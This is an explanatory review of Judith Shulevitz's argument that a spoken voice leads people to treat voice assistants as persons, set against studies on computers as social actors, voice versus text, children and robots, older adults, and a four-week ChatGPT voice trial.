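# Judith Shulevitz on why a spoken voice makes people treat machines as persons

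## Shulevitz's argument about the spoken voice

Judith Shulevitz is an American journalist, editor and culture critic. She was a founding editor of the online magazine *Slate*, wrote *The Sabbath World* (2010) and is a contributing writer for *The Atlantic*. Since 2014 she has argued that people cannot help responding to a talking device as if someone were there, and that this response can grow into a bond that the device's maker can use.

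Shulevitz made the argument in two essays. "Siri, You're Messing Up a Generation of Children" appeared in *The New Republic* in April 2014, when she was a senior editor there. It opens with her ten-year-old daughter asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about the meaning of life, then calling it stupid and telling it that it was fired. The second essay, which is much longer, was *The Atlantic*'s cover story in November 2018, titled "Alexa, Should We Trust You?" online and "Alexa, How Will You Change Us?" in print. For that essay, she talked to designers at Amazon and Google and to scientists who teach computers to recognize emotion, and wrote mostly about adults, including herself. She repeated the argument in broadcast interviews, sometimes in stronger terms than in print.

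Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are voice assistants, software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. A smart speaker, such as the Amazon Echo, is a household loudspeaker with microphones for using a voice assistant. An assistant's persona is the character its designers create and express through its voice, wording and humor. Prosody means the features of speech beyond the words, such as pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm. Some researchers call these features paralinguistic cues.

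Other terms describe the people doing the talking, and they distinguish some things that Shulevitz's essays conflate. Someone can react socially to a machine, for example by being polite to it, without believing anything in particular about it. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, held that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know that computers are machines. This thesis is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Social presence is the sense that one is with another person or person-like being. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and a person who does so in earnest believes that there is a mind behind the voice. Becoming attached to the voice is different from both reacting to it socially and believing that it has a mind. Emotional dependence, which researchers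 measure by questionnaire, means needing contact with a chatbot or a person to feel well. Self-disclosure is telling someone or something private facts or feelings.

### The steps

Shulevitz never set her reasoning out as a list. Put together from the essays and interviews, it runs like this:

1. For most of human history, a voice meant that a person was near. In 2014 Shulevitz put the period at about 200,000 years, during which *Homo sapiens* had only other humans to chat with. In 2018 she wrote of millions of years of reacting to human vocalizations, and only a century and a half of voices that can come apart from their source.
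2. Prosody carries identity and emotion, and listeners process it without choosing to. This comes mainly from the 2018 essay. The 2014 essay has a shorter version, in which a voice gives away gender, age and authority, and listeners take these as signs of a real personality.
3. Knowing that the speaker is software does not stop the response. Both essays have this step, with a difference. In 2014 Shulevitz allowed that manufactured speech may fool people only "for a moment or two". The 2018 essay has no such limit.
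4. A voice without a body invites projection. In 2014 she wrote that it lets loose fantasies which a visible body would keep in check. In 2018 she added that a voice is at its uncanniest when listeners cannot locate its owner.
5. People therefore confide in it. This step belongs to the 2018 essay and the interviews.
6. A device that can hear feeling in a voice, and answer with feeling, will become a companion. This is a forecast, again from 2018.

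The forecast depends on technology that smart speakers did not yet have. Shulevitz describes how Affectiva, a Boston company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was trying to build it. Workers in Cairo listened to recorded speech and labeled the emotion in it, along with the grunts, giggles and pauses. Three to five of them had to agree on each label, and an hour of speech could take 20 hours of labor. Given enough labeled examples, a computer could label further recordings by itself. Shulevitz expected that software able to break a sad voice into its acoustic parts would soon be able to assemble a sympathetic one. Taniya Mishra, who led Affectiva's work on voice, told her that she dreamed of a car she could complain to at the end of the day. It would keep track of her moods, remark that she always felt this way on a certain weekday, and perhaps play a song that had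 cheered her up before. Shulevitz wrote that such a device would no longer be an assistant.

She put this most strongly on the public-history program BackStory. In *Alexa, I'm lonely*, she predicted that once assistants could read and respond to emotions, it would be "unbelievably hard" not to react to them as if they were human and form real emotional bonds with them.

### "I'm lonely"

Shulevitz's best-known example is her own behavior. She works at home, and she told CBS News' *How will digital assistants like Alexa or Siri change us?* that she became interested in the subject when she caught herself telling her device she was lonely. She would not have told her husband, who might have taken it the wrong way. In the essay she says she would usually confess this only to her therapist. The device was Google Assistant, which she had set to a chipper, young-sounding male voice. The announcement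 of her interview on RadioWest's *Alexa, Can We Trust You?* (2019) says she confessed to Alexa, which had no male voice at the time. The assistant answered, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug", and offered a joke or some music. She found this somewhat comforting, but told CBS that she was shocked at herself afterwards.

This example shows several of the steps. The voice's prosody suggests a cheerful young man, and Shulevitz projects the rest. Even during a weather forecast she pictures a good-looking waiter who also acts, though nothing in the forecast calls for one. Knowing that programmers wrote the line about the hug in advance does not stop her from responding to the voice as a person. She writes that "he's just software," but then adds that she doesn't know, because evolution has not prepared her to. She also confides in the voice more than once.

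The exchange falls short of companionship. The software matched a phrase to a stored reply without analyzing her voice for loneliness. Shulevitz told BackStory that the exchange was a simulation of companionship which could "kind of do the job". But she writes in the essay that she now keeps her smart speakers unplugged when she does not plan to use them for a while, which is hard to reconcile with much of a bond. The example also cannot show that the voice made the difference, since she had no silent version of the assistant to type to. Her account is candid and well observed, but it covers only her own experience and is mainly useful for clarifying what would have to be tested.

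### The evolutionary explanation

Nass made the first three steps of this argument before Shulevitz did. With Scott Brave, also at Stanford, he published *Wired for Speech* (2005), a book about how people react to voice interfaces. According to Richard Sproat's review (2006), the book's first theme is that users know they are dealing with an automated system but cannot help treating it as another human, and they apply the same prejudices to it. The second is that designers cannot avoid this. If they make a voice of ambiguous gender, for instance, users find the system weird.

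Some of the details match too. Both of Shulevitz's essays mention that an unborn child knows its mother's voice, and Peter Robinson, in *Bypassing qwerty, PC gets flirty*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, lists the same fact among the things that *Wired for Speech* explains. In 2014 Shulevitz wrote that processing speech draws on more parts of the brain than any other mental function. Nass has nearly the same sentence in *Synthetic Language*, an undated essay for the American broadcaster PBS. He uses it to support the claim that humans evolved to *talk*, and turns to listening only in the next paragraph, whereas Shulevitz's argument depends on its being true of listening. She names no source for it beyond a general mention of evolutionary theorists.

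In 2018 Shulevitz credits only one sentence to Nass, that the brain is "wired to view every aspect of every human utterance as meaningful", and she does not name its source. It fits what Nass wrote for PBS, that people rapidly sort voices by gender, personality, emotion and place of origin, using cues such as pitch, cadence and volume, then decide on that basis whom to like and trust. But the quoted sentence is about human utterances. Shulevitz extends it to machines in her next paragraph, saying that listeners cannot suspend all this effort just because a voice is "humanoid rather than human". Nass would have agreed. He wrote that more than 50 studies, in his laboratory and elsewhere, showed people treating voice technology by the rules they apply to one another. Those experiments support the extension, and the sentence about the brain adds little to them.

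The evolutionary argument is that if only people can speak, a listener gains nothing by checking whether a voice belongs to a person, and does better to work out immediately who it is and what they want. That would explain a fast first reaction, but it does much less to explain how long the reaction lasts, or whether a listener who has owned an Echo for two years still has it. Shulevitz's changing figures don't help, since 200,000 years of conversation might have left different habits than millions of years of calls and cries.

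Radio also poses a problem for her argument. In the Atlantic essay, she cites it as proof of the voice's political power, with Hitler's rallies and Roosevelt's fireside chats as examples. Radio voices have no visible body either, and their prosody is entirely human, yet listeners do not generally tell the newsreader that they are lonely. Unlike a radio, an assistant answers, so some of what Shulevitz attributes to the voice may be due to getting a reply, and a typed reply might have part of the same effect.

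Nass and Brave also drew different conclusions from the premise they share with Shulevitz. They wanted to know which voice suits which task, and which makes a product description more believable. Shulevitz added the points about the bodiless voice, the confession and the companion, drawing on other sources.

### Humans listening to humans

The most philosophical of them is Walter Ong, the scholar of oral culture who wrote *Orality and Literacy*. Shulevitz quotes his claim that the spoken word "manifests human beings to one another as conscious interiors". She concludes that speech makes people treat assistants as if they had minds, though she calls the assistants "faux-conscious nonpersons". Ong was describing speech between human beings, who do have conscious interiors. It is reasonable to guess that a voice with no mind behind it gives the same impression, but Ong does not make that claim.

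Diana Van Lancker Sidtis, a speech and language scholar at New York University, referred Shulevitz to an essay she had written about frogs. Each frog in the ancient swamp had its own croak, which told other frogs who and where it was. Human voices still carry this kind of information along with language, revealing the speaker's sex, size and level of stress. This is good evidence that prosody matters to listeners. It also makes a synthetic voice odd, because the voice has all the marks of a particular body but no such body is present. Shulevitz adds that voices can reveal some feelings better than faces, because most people control their vocal muscles less well. An assistant has no suppressed boredom or anger to reveal, so its voice cannot have this advantage for the same reason.

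Shulevitz uses Freud's couch in both essays, but to make different points. In 2014 she wrote that an unseen voice encourages fantasy, and that this is why Freud had analysts sit behind their patients. In 2018 she wrote that the arrangement helps the analyst listen harder and frees patients to unburden themselves, because they have no smiles or scowls to watch. She discusses this alongside a 2017 study of how well people read one another's feelings by voice alone. Both points are plausible, but a patient on the couch knows that a trained person is sitting a few feet away, and may talk freely for that reason.

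Shulevitz's claim about the unborn child is the weakest of her four supports. She says that people associate an unseen voice with nourishment and comfort before they are born, so disembodied voices awaken a primal yearning. But the child recognizes one familiar voice and hears it from inside its mother's body, so the voice is unseen but hardly disembodied. That experience is very different from hearing a stranger's voice come out of a plastic cylinder.

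### Reaction, belief and bond

Even if the automatic reaction is as strong as Shulevitz says, her own anecdotes show that people can have it without believing in the machine's feelings or becoming attached to it. For a few days in the summer of 2018, a software glitch made her Alexa end every exchange by whispering "Sweet dreams". Part of her wanted to believe that Alexa meant it, but she knew that it was a glitch. Her sister-in-law bickered with an Echo for two years, as passionately as if it were a relative, and then shut it in a closet. She reacted to it socially but showed no visible attachment. Microsoft had a similar experience with two products. Nass's research inspired its "Bob" interface and, later, the animated office assistant Clippy, and Sproat notes that neither was well received.

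Shulevitz also gives two explanations of why people confide in machines, and they are in tension. For most of the argument, she says that people open up because the voice makes the device seem like a person. But when she asks why anyone would turn to a computer for solace, she answers that people can reveal shameful feelings to a machine without feeling shame, because it is not a person. She cites the psychologist Jonathan Gratch, who says that people worry less about the impression they make on a machine. She told the assistant what she would not tell her husband because the assistant could not take it the wrong way, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The two can be reconciled if the ideal confidant is enough like a person to be worth talking to and enough like a machine to be safe. Shulevitz comes close to saying this but does not. The difference matters for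 her forecast, because people might confide less in an assistant that seemed more convincingly like a person.

Hmm Daily's *The Worst Thing We Read Yesterday* (October 2018) did not dispute the psychology in Shulevitz's argument but objected to her tone. The critic called her reporting wide-ranging and thorough, quoted the passage about loneliness, and asked whether worry was an adequate response. The critic compared her tone to that of *The New Yorker* as Robert Warshow had described it in 1947, when he said the magazine offered educated readers a comfortable attitude toward capitalism that spared them any actual conflict with it. The critic held that presenting something nonhuman as human is "inherently evil", and that the only worthwhile way to talk to a smart speaker is with a hammer. This objection needs fewer premises than Shulevitz's argument, because if the presentation is wrong in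 itself, it doesn't matter whether users ever become attached. But the critic's evidence that technology companies do not care whom they harm is mostly about Facebook, which carries messages between people, and it does little to show that smart speakers belong in the same class.

Shulevitz (2021) returned to machine companions in *The Radiant Inner Life of a Robot*, a review of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* for *The Atlantic*. Klara is an Artificial Friend, a robot sold in a store as a companion for children. She notices details that most people miss, wonders how it would feel to know that your child did not want you, and is sad when a beggar and his dog seem to have died. She is the opposite of the companions Shulevitz expected in 2018, which would express a lot of emotion but feel none. Ishiguro's readers can see Klara's thoughts directly, while the owner of a smart speaker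 can judge it only by its voice.

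## Laboratory tests of what a voice adds

To measure how much of a response like Shulevitz's comes from the voice, an experimenter can have some people hear a machine's words and others read them. Few of the experiments that support her argument make this comparison. Nass mostly compared one computer with another, and the research on disclosure that Shulevitz cites compared a computer with a human listener.

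### Replacing a person with a computer

Nass developed his method with Byron Reeves, who also taught communication at Stanford. Reeves and Nass (1996) describe the steps in *The Media Equation*. The researcher picks a published finding about how people treat one another, for example that they like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. Replacing the person who gives the praise with a computer yields the prediction that people will like a computer that flatters them. The researcher then repeats the original experiment with a computer in place of a human tutor. If the results match, people apply the rule to computers too.

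The method does not rely on participants to say whether they treat computers as people, which they nearly always deny. Its weakness is that the data on how people treat each other come from an older study by other researchers. Matching results show that people follow the same rule with a computer as with a person, but not that they follow it as strongly.

Nass used the method to study voices in an experiment he published with Jonathan Steuer in 1993. They borrowed the rule that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. A computer taught each of 88 students aloud and tested them, and a spoken evaluation then assessed how well the tutor had done. Three things varied independently, which made eight groups: whether the evaluation was in the tutor's voice or another, whether it came from the tutor's machine or a second one, and whether it praised or criticized the tutor.

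Students told "self" from "other" by the voice, regardless of which machine it came from. They treated two voices from one machine as two speakers, and the same voice from two machines as a single speaker. They thought better of the tutor when a different voice praised it than when it praised itself. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), people who knew computers well also treated different voices as distinct agents. But Nass told the Stanford University News Service about another experiment in which two machines shared one voice and each still had its own social role.

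A voice helps people decide who is speaking, and can matter more than the computer it comes from. But because all 88 students heard a voice, the experiment cannot show whether they would have been less ready to treat a silent computer as a person.

The politeness studies come closer to testing that. Reeves and Nass illustrate the rule with Ed Koch, the New York mayor who used to ask crowds, "How am I doing?" People who would tell Koch he was doing fine might be franker with a pollster. Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) tested whether people are polite to a computer in the same way. The computer presented facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, tested participants on them, and then announced that it had done very well as a tutor. Participants rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper.

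In the first study, 30 people used a computer that communicated only in text and called itself "this computer", never "I". Even so, participants gave it higher ratings when it asked about itself, and their ratings varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite. In the second study, another 30 people heard the computer speak, and the result was the same.

Reeves and Nass argue that the participants were not being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking about a programmer, and people who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. Politeness to that person should therefore have raised the ratings given on both machines.

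Shulevitz uses Nass to argue that voices are special, but text alone produced the effect in these studies, so CASA does not show that a voice adds anything. Reeves and Nass accepted this, writing that the presence of voices was "apparently no big deal" for creating social presence, because people need so little prompting. A voice might still strengthen the reaction. The studies had only ten people in each group and tested text and voice in separate experiments, so only a very large difference between the two would have been visible.

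The studies also don't show that anyone believed the computer had feelings. In the talk abstract *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) called the effect anthropomorphism. By 1996 he and Reeves had rejected the word, which they took to mean a mistaken belief that an object is human. They thought this belief was rare, and they had deliberately chosen participants who used computers every day and were unlikely to hold it.

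### Speech against text

In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley asked people whether a human or a computer had created a script. Some people read the script, and others heard a human voice speak it. When the script came from human speech, 80.8% of listeners and 53.6% of readers answered "human". When a computer had generated it, 60.0% of listeners and 32.3% of readers gave that answer. Hearing the script raised the share who answered "human" by 27 to 28 points, whether or not the answer was correct.

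Experiment 4 tested which part of the voice made the difference. Some actors took the writer's point of view and put thought and feeling into the words, while others read as if the words meant nothing. Of the people who heard the expressive voice, 65.0% answered "human", compared with 50.3% of those who heard the flat voice and 47.2% of those who read the text. Variation in pitch statistically accounted for much of the gap between the two voices. A speaker's pitch rises and falls with emphasis, doubt and changes of mind, so listeners can hear something of the thinking behind the words. These results are good support for Shulevitz's claim about prosody, but they also limit it, because a voice without much prosody had little effect.

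People who watched a silent video of an actor speaking, with the script in subtitles, were no more likely to answer "human" than people who only read the script. The question was who had created the words, and a person can recite a computer's text as easily as their own. The video showed that someone was speaking, but hearing the speaker's intonation also suggested that the speaker was thinking.

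The experiments are only a limited test of Shulevitz's argument, because the listeners heard human beings speak and judged who had written the words, not whether a device had a mind. Someone can hear Google Assistant say it wishes it had arms, conclude correctly that a human being wrote the line, and still not think the device has a mind.

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of someone interacting with either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. Each machine had four voices that differed in how human they sounded. Voice and body each affected how humanlike people rated the machine, and voice may have had the stronger influence. Neither had a significant effect on trust. The participants watched someone else's conversation and had no text version to compare it with, so the experiment is better evidence about which voice to choose than about whether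 to have one. It does suggest that a machine can seem more human without people trusting it more.

### Talking, typing and confiding

Shulevitz cites Jonathan Gratch to explain why people confide in machines. In his best-known experiment on this, published with Gale Lucas and others in 2014, people talked with an animated interviewer on a screen. The experimenters told some of them that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer worried less about the impression they made and disclosed more. Both groups heard the interviewer speak, so the experiment did not compare voice with text and cannot show that a voice makes people disclose more. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer labeled "human" than one labeled "computer".

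The other study Shulevitz cites, published by Michael Kraus in *American Psychologist* in 2017, is meant to show how much a voice reveals. Kraus found that people judged others' emotions more accurately when they only heard them than when they could also see them. The speakers were human, so they had emotions that listeners could judge rightly or wrongly. Listeners did worst in the one condition where a computerized voice read a transcript. That fits the poor results for the flat voice in Schroeder and Epley's experiment, and gives no reason to think that people would read more into an assistant because they cannot see it.

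Schroeder and Schroeder's experiment in *Trusting in Machines* (2018) came much closer to Shulevitz's situation. They recruited 304 passers-by on a street corner near a Californian university to try Cleverbot, a chatbot app, in exchange for food. Some people talked to Cleverbot and others typed. Independently of this, it answered some people aloud and others in writing. Everyone received the same short list of questions to ask, including what the meaning of life is and whether Cleverbot was their friend. The experimenters then said they wanted to turn Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and asked which of 12 things people would let it have, ranging from their calendar to their credit card number.

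People who talked to Cleverbot were willing to share 6.45 of the 12 on average, compared with 5.53 for those who typed. Whether Cleverbot replied aloud made no difference to this or to anthropomorphism, which the survey measured by asking, among other things, how intelligent Cleverbot seemed and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own.

Schroeder and Schroeder had expected talking to have this effect because earlier research found that speaking weakens self-control. People choosing between an apple and candy tend to make the more indulgent choice if they say it aloud. This is only one possible explanation, and talking may simply feel more sociable. The people who talked did not report trusting Cleverbot any more than those who typed. Ticking a box for location access is also very different from telling a device that one is lonely. Still, Shulevitz spoke her confession aloud, and speaking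 may have prompted it as much as the young man's voice she had chosen.

An older experiment suggests that speaking can also make people more guarded. In 1997 Nass and a colleague named Gorin asked people questions to which the honest answer and the respectable answer differed, such as whether they ever lied. Those who spoke to the computer gave more respectable answers than those who used a mouse, a keyboard or handwriting. Both results can be true, since a person can protect their image and still hand over their contacts, but together they weaken the claim that talking aloud simply makes people open up.

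Cleverbot's voice had no detectable effect, but the app used the standard iPhone voices, and Schroeder and Schroeder suggest that these may not have sounded human enough. That is plausible, given how little effect the flat voice had in 2016, and a more expressive voice might have made a difference.

### Whether people still treat computers as social actors

Nass's method does not directly compare computers with people, but Shechtman and Horowitz did so in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They had 130 students discuss, in writing, which of 12 items salvaged from a plane crash would best help them survive in a desert. All the replies came from the same stock of prewritten lines, but some students thought a computer program was answering and others thought it was a student in the next room.

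The students wrote more to the supposed person, 34.9 words per comment compared with 27.9 to the supposed program. The difference was larger for remarks that concerned the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures, commands, concessions and sarcasm. Students made an average of 11.9 of these to the supposed person and 2.8 to the supposed program. Assertive students who met a bossy partner responded with annoyance and sarcasm if they thought the partner was human, but stayed calm if they thought the same lines came from a program.

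Shulevitz holds that knowing the speaker is software does not stop the social response. In this experiment, that knowledge reduced the response by about three-quarters but did not eliminate it. The 2.8 remarks that remained could reflect the automatic reaction Nass described, or just the difficulty of using ordinary language without social phrases. A voice might have narrowed the gap, and Shechtman and Horowitz listed voice among the features future research should examine.

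Attempts to repeat Nass's findings have raised further doubts. Benedikt Leichtmann and Verena Nitsch (2020) tried the politeness test with a robot and concluded that the effect was less robust than earlier work had suggested. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original text experiment as closely as possible, using its scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Average ratings in the original experiment were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, but in Heyselaar's they were 5.7 on both. Ratings on the same computer were also no more uniform, so Heyselaar found neither sign of politeness.

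This is strong evidence against the original effect, which rested on 20 people in the two groups that Heyselaar compared. The reason for the different result is less clear. Only the ratings given on a different computer changed from the original study, rising to the level of the polite answers. Heyselaar mentions one possible explanation, that people now assume computers share everything through the cloud and so may have been polite on both machines. Or Dutch students in 2022 may just have given higher ratings than Stanford students three decades earlier.

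Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation for the result. In the early 1990s, people mostly used computers for word processing and email, and a machine that praised itself was new to them. On this view, CASA holds for emerging technology and stops holding as people get used to it. Heyselaar points out that researchers found the effect with voice navigation in 2005, with a lost robot in 2016 and with Alexa, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likable and less believable with each conversation.

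The pattern is suggestive, but Heyselaar sorted the technologies into new and old after getting the results. Robots seem unlikely to have stopped being novel between 2016 and 2021, since hardly anyone had acquired one. A proper test would measure each participant's experience with a device beforehand.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, had already proposed another explanation, that people may still respond to machines without thinking, but use habits learned from dealing with machines. Someone who says "Alexa, timer, ten minutes" without a please may simply have learned to talk to Alexa that way, rather than be suppressing an urge to be polite. Gambino and colleagues also note that CASA applies only to machines with "enough" social cues, and that nobody has defined how many are enough. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that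 the machine in a failed experiment had too few.

Both explanations count against the evolutionary argument that Shulevitz shares with Nass. Reeves and Nass wrote that the response applies to everyone and that "thinking will not make it go away". If the response has disappeared, people have learned to respond differently, because evolution could not have removed it in 30 years. They might learn to do the same with voices.

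Heyselaar's computers did not speak, however, so a defender of Shulevitz can still argue that people have got used to text on a screen but cannot get used to speech. One way to test this would be to repeat the spoken version of the politeness study with long-time smart speaker owners and with people who have never used one. The test would need an expressive voice as well as a flat one, because the flat voice had so little effect in 2016. A four-week trial has since compared voice and text in a modern chatbot, but it measured loneliness and emotional dependence, which are closer to the bond Shulevitz predicted than to a first reaction.

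## Children, older people and lonely adults as users

People first react to a voice within seconds, but the bond that Shulevitz predicted would take weeks or years to form. A single laboratory session can show how people behave toward a machine and what they believe about it right afterwards. To find out whether people become attached, researchers have to follow them over time, and they can attribute the result to the voice only if they randomly assign who hears one.

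### Robovie and the closet

The main evidence about children in Shulevitz's 2014 essay is an experiment by Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot with arms and a moving head and eyes (*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, 2012). For about 15 minutes Robovie showed each child an aquarium, chatted about coral, asked for a hug and played the guessing game "I Spy". A second experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn to guess and told the robot to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it hurt its feelings. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and led it away by the arm as it said it was scared of the closet.

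An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes. These are the shares who took Robovie's side on some of the questions:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| It was unfair to stop Robovie's game | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
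| Robovie should be paid for teaching | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also counted how many children gave a moral reason and said the act would be wrong even in a country where it was customary. By this stricter test, 31% judged the treatment of Robovie immoral, compared with 74% for a person.

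Shulevitz concludes that children place such machines somewhere between alive and not alive, and quotes a child who called Robovie "half living, half not". But in the interviews, more children said that Robovie was not alive (48%) than gave an in-between answer or would not choose (38%). The other 14% said that it was alive. Since 60% credited Robovie with feelings, at least a few must have thought that it could have feelings without being alive.

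Most of these children said outright that the robot had feelings, whereas the adults Nass studied were polite to computers but denied believing that the machines had any. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were just playing along, partly because of a study by Rachel Severson, one of Kahn's co-authors. She asked children of 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. The children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the dinosaur.

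The experiment provides much less evidence about voices. Robovie had a body, which 94% of the children hugged, and it told them that it had feelings. A hidden operator controlled it, though 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was doing so. Shulevitz describes its voice as unmistakably electronic, and the flat voice in Schroeder and Epley's experiment had little effect, so the robot's words and movements may explain most of the children's response. The children also could not have become very attached to Robovie in 15 minutes, and the 84% who said that they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely were guessing how they would feel.

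### How children speak to Alexa

A smart speaker has no arms or eyes, so it is a better test of the voice's effect. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (2024), Cohn, Barreda and colleagues recorded 117 adults and children aged 7 to 12 as they spoke to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. The Echo and the experimenter followed the same script and misheard the participants equally often. If people treat a talking device as a person, they should speak to the Echo the same way they speak to the experimenter.

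Both children and adults drew out their sentences and raised their pitch for Alexa, much as people do in a noisy room. Children raised their pitch more than adults, and raised it further after Alexa misheard them. Cohn and colleagues think children have learned to expect trouble being understood. In an earlier study they cite, a voice assistant responded correctly to only half of the requests from children aged 5 to 10. The changes in speech support the proposal by Gambino and colleagues that people form separate habits for dealing with machines.

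The researchers also asked whether Alexa seemed like a real person. Adults and children gave the same range of answers, from yes to no, and the researchers found no sign that the children's way of speaking came from stronger anthropomorphism. But the estimate was imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the age groups. Younger children may differ. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which children aged 5 to 7 kept personifying their voice assistants and showed emotional attachment to them over time. In another study, of YouTube videos, children asked assistants whether they were married. The children could have believed the assistant was a person, been joking, or been trying to find out what it was.

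### Rudeness

In *The New Republic*, Shulevitz describes a mother who asked Philip Galanes, a *New York Times* advice columnist, what to do about a ten-year-old who had called Siri a "stupid idiot". Galanes told her to stop him, saying that insulting a virtual companion is practice for insulting people. Shulevitz calls this clueless. She writes that children yell at toys all the time, and that this is how they work through their aggression.

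Later in the same essay she is much more worried. She quotes Kahn asking whether a robot that does everything a child demands would create a master-servant relationship. Kahn told her that the children regarded Robovie as "slave-like", and she adds that growing up in a slaveholding society coarsens people. She could hold both views if an outburst at Siri has no lasting effect but years of giving orders do, though she does not say so. In comparing this with slavery, she also assumes what is in question. Slaveholders' children learned to despise human beings, and a child who thinks that a person can own a robot has not obviously learned to do that.

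Kahn and colleagues did not test whether mistreating robots leads to mistreating people, but they argued that it would be "a lot to hope for" that it does not, given research on violent television and video games. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) came closer to a test in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* An animated character taught 22 children to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Most then said it to a parent who started speaking slowly, but few said it to a researcher. Children can evidently carry habits learned from a machine into conversations with people, although these children seem to have been selective about whom they said the word to, and the study used a silly word rather than an insult.

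There is also some evidence of a different kind of carry-over. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment by Kim and McGill (2023) in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers, though no one in the experiment had been rude to a robot. If the result holds up, the danger lies in machines seeming human at all, and teaching children to say please to Alexa might do nothing to reduce it.

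### Older people

Shulevitz mentions older people only once, in a parenthetical remark that robotic baby harp seals had begun to serve as companions for the elderly. The seals do not talk, which makes them an awkward example for her argument about voice. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) tested one of these seals, called Paro, with 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand. Residents who spent two hours a week with Paro for 12 weeks became less lonely than those who went to the usual activities. They met Paro in groups, and it gave them something to talk about with one another, so some of the benefit may have come from the other residents, but none of it required the machine to have a human voice.

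With voice assistants, the evidence is closer to Shulevitz's account of herself. For *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven older adults for three weeks and interviewed them. The participants alternated between treating the device as company and as an object, and loneliness was one of the things that made them more likely to treat it as company. A study of seven people cannot show how common this is, or whether the device made anyone less lonely. But the interviews suggest that someone can treat the same voice as a companion in the evening and as a kitchen timer the next morning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot help responding to a voice as a person.

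### Voice against text for four weeks

The most direct test of Shulevitz's forecast is a trial that researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice with a professional, distant manner, or a livelier, engaging voice. They also had people talk about either personal matters, practical matters or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

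The voices came from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model takes in the user's speech as audio and replies in audio. This is close to the technology Shulevitz was waiting for in 2018. If she is right, people who heard the engaging voice should have become the most attached.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the first analysis, from March 2025, which suggested the opposite. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those who typed. The advantage shrank with heavier use, and people who spent a long time with the neutral voice ended up with less human contact and more problematic use than people who typed for as long.

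That analysis compares people with equal usage, so it leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping them talking. A voice may affect how long people talk, and the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of voice, text or topic on any of the four outcomes. This is the result to rely on. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial could probably have detected an average difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large effect of voice on the typical user over four weeks is unlikely.

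The study could still have missed some of what Shulevitz had in mind. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, when an early bond would already have formed. They assigned each participant a voice, whereas Shulevitz had picked hers, that of a cheerful young man. Participants who were given a voice could also type. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who joined finished the study, which can bias a randomized comparison if people dropped out of the three modes for different reasons.

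People who spent more time with the chatbot did worse, whichever mode they had. Because participants chose how much to use it, the trial does not show whether the chatbot made them worse off or whether people who were already struggling used it more.

### ChatGPT's voice users

Outside the trial, spoken conversations do tend to be more emotional. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, looking for signs such as users seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones.

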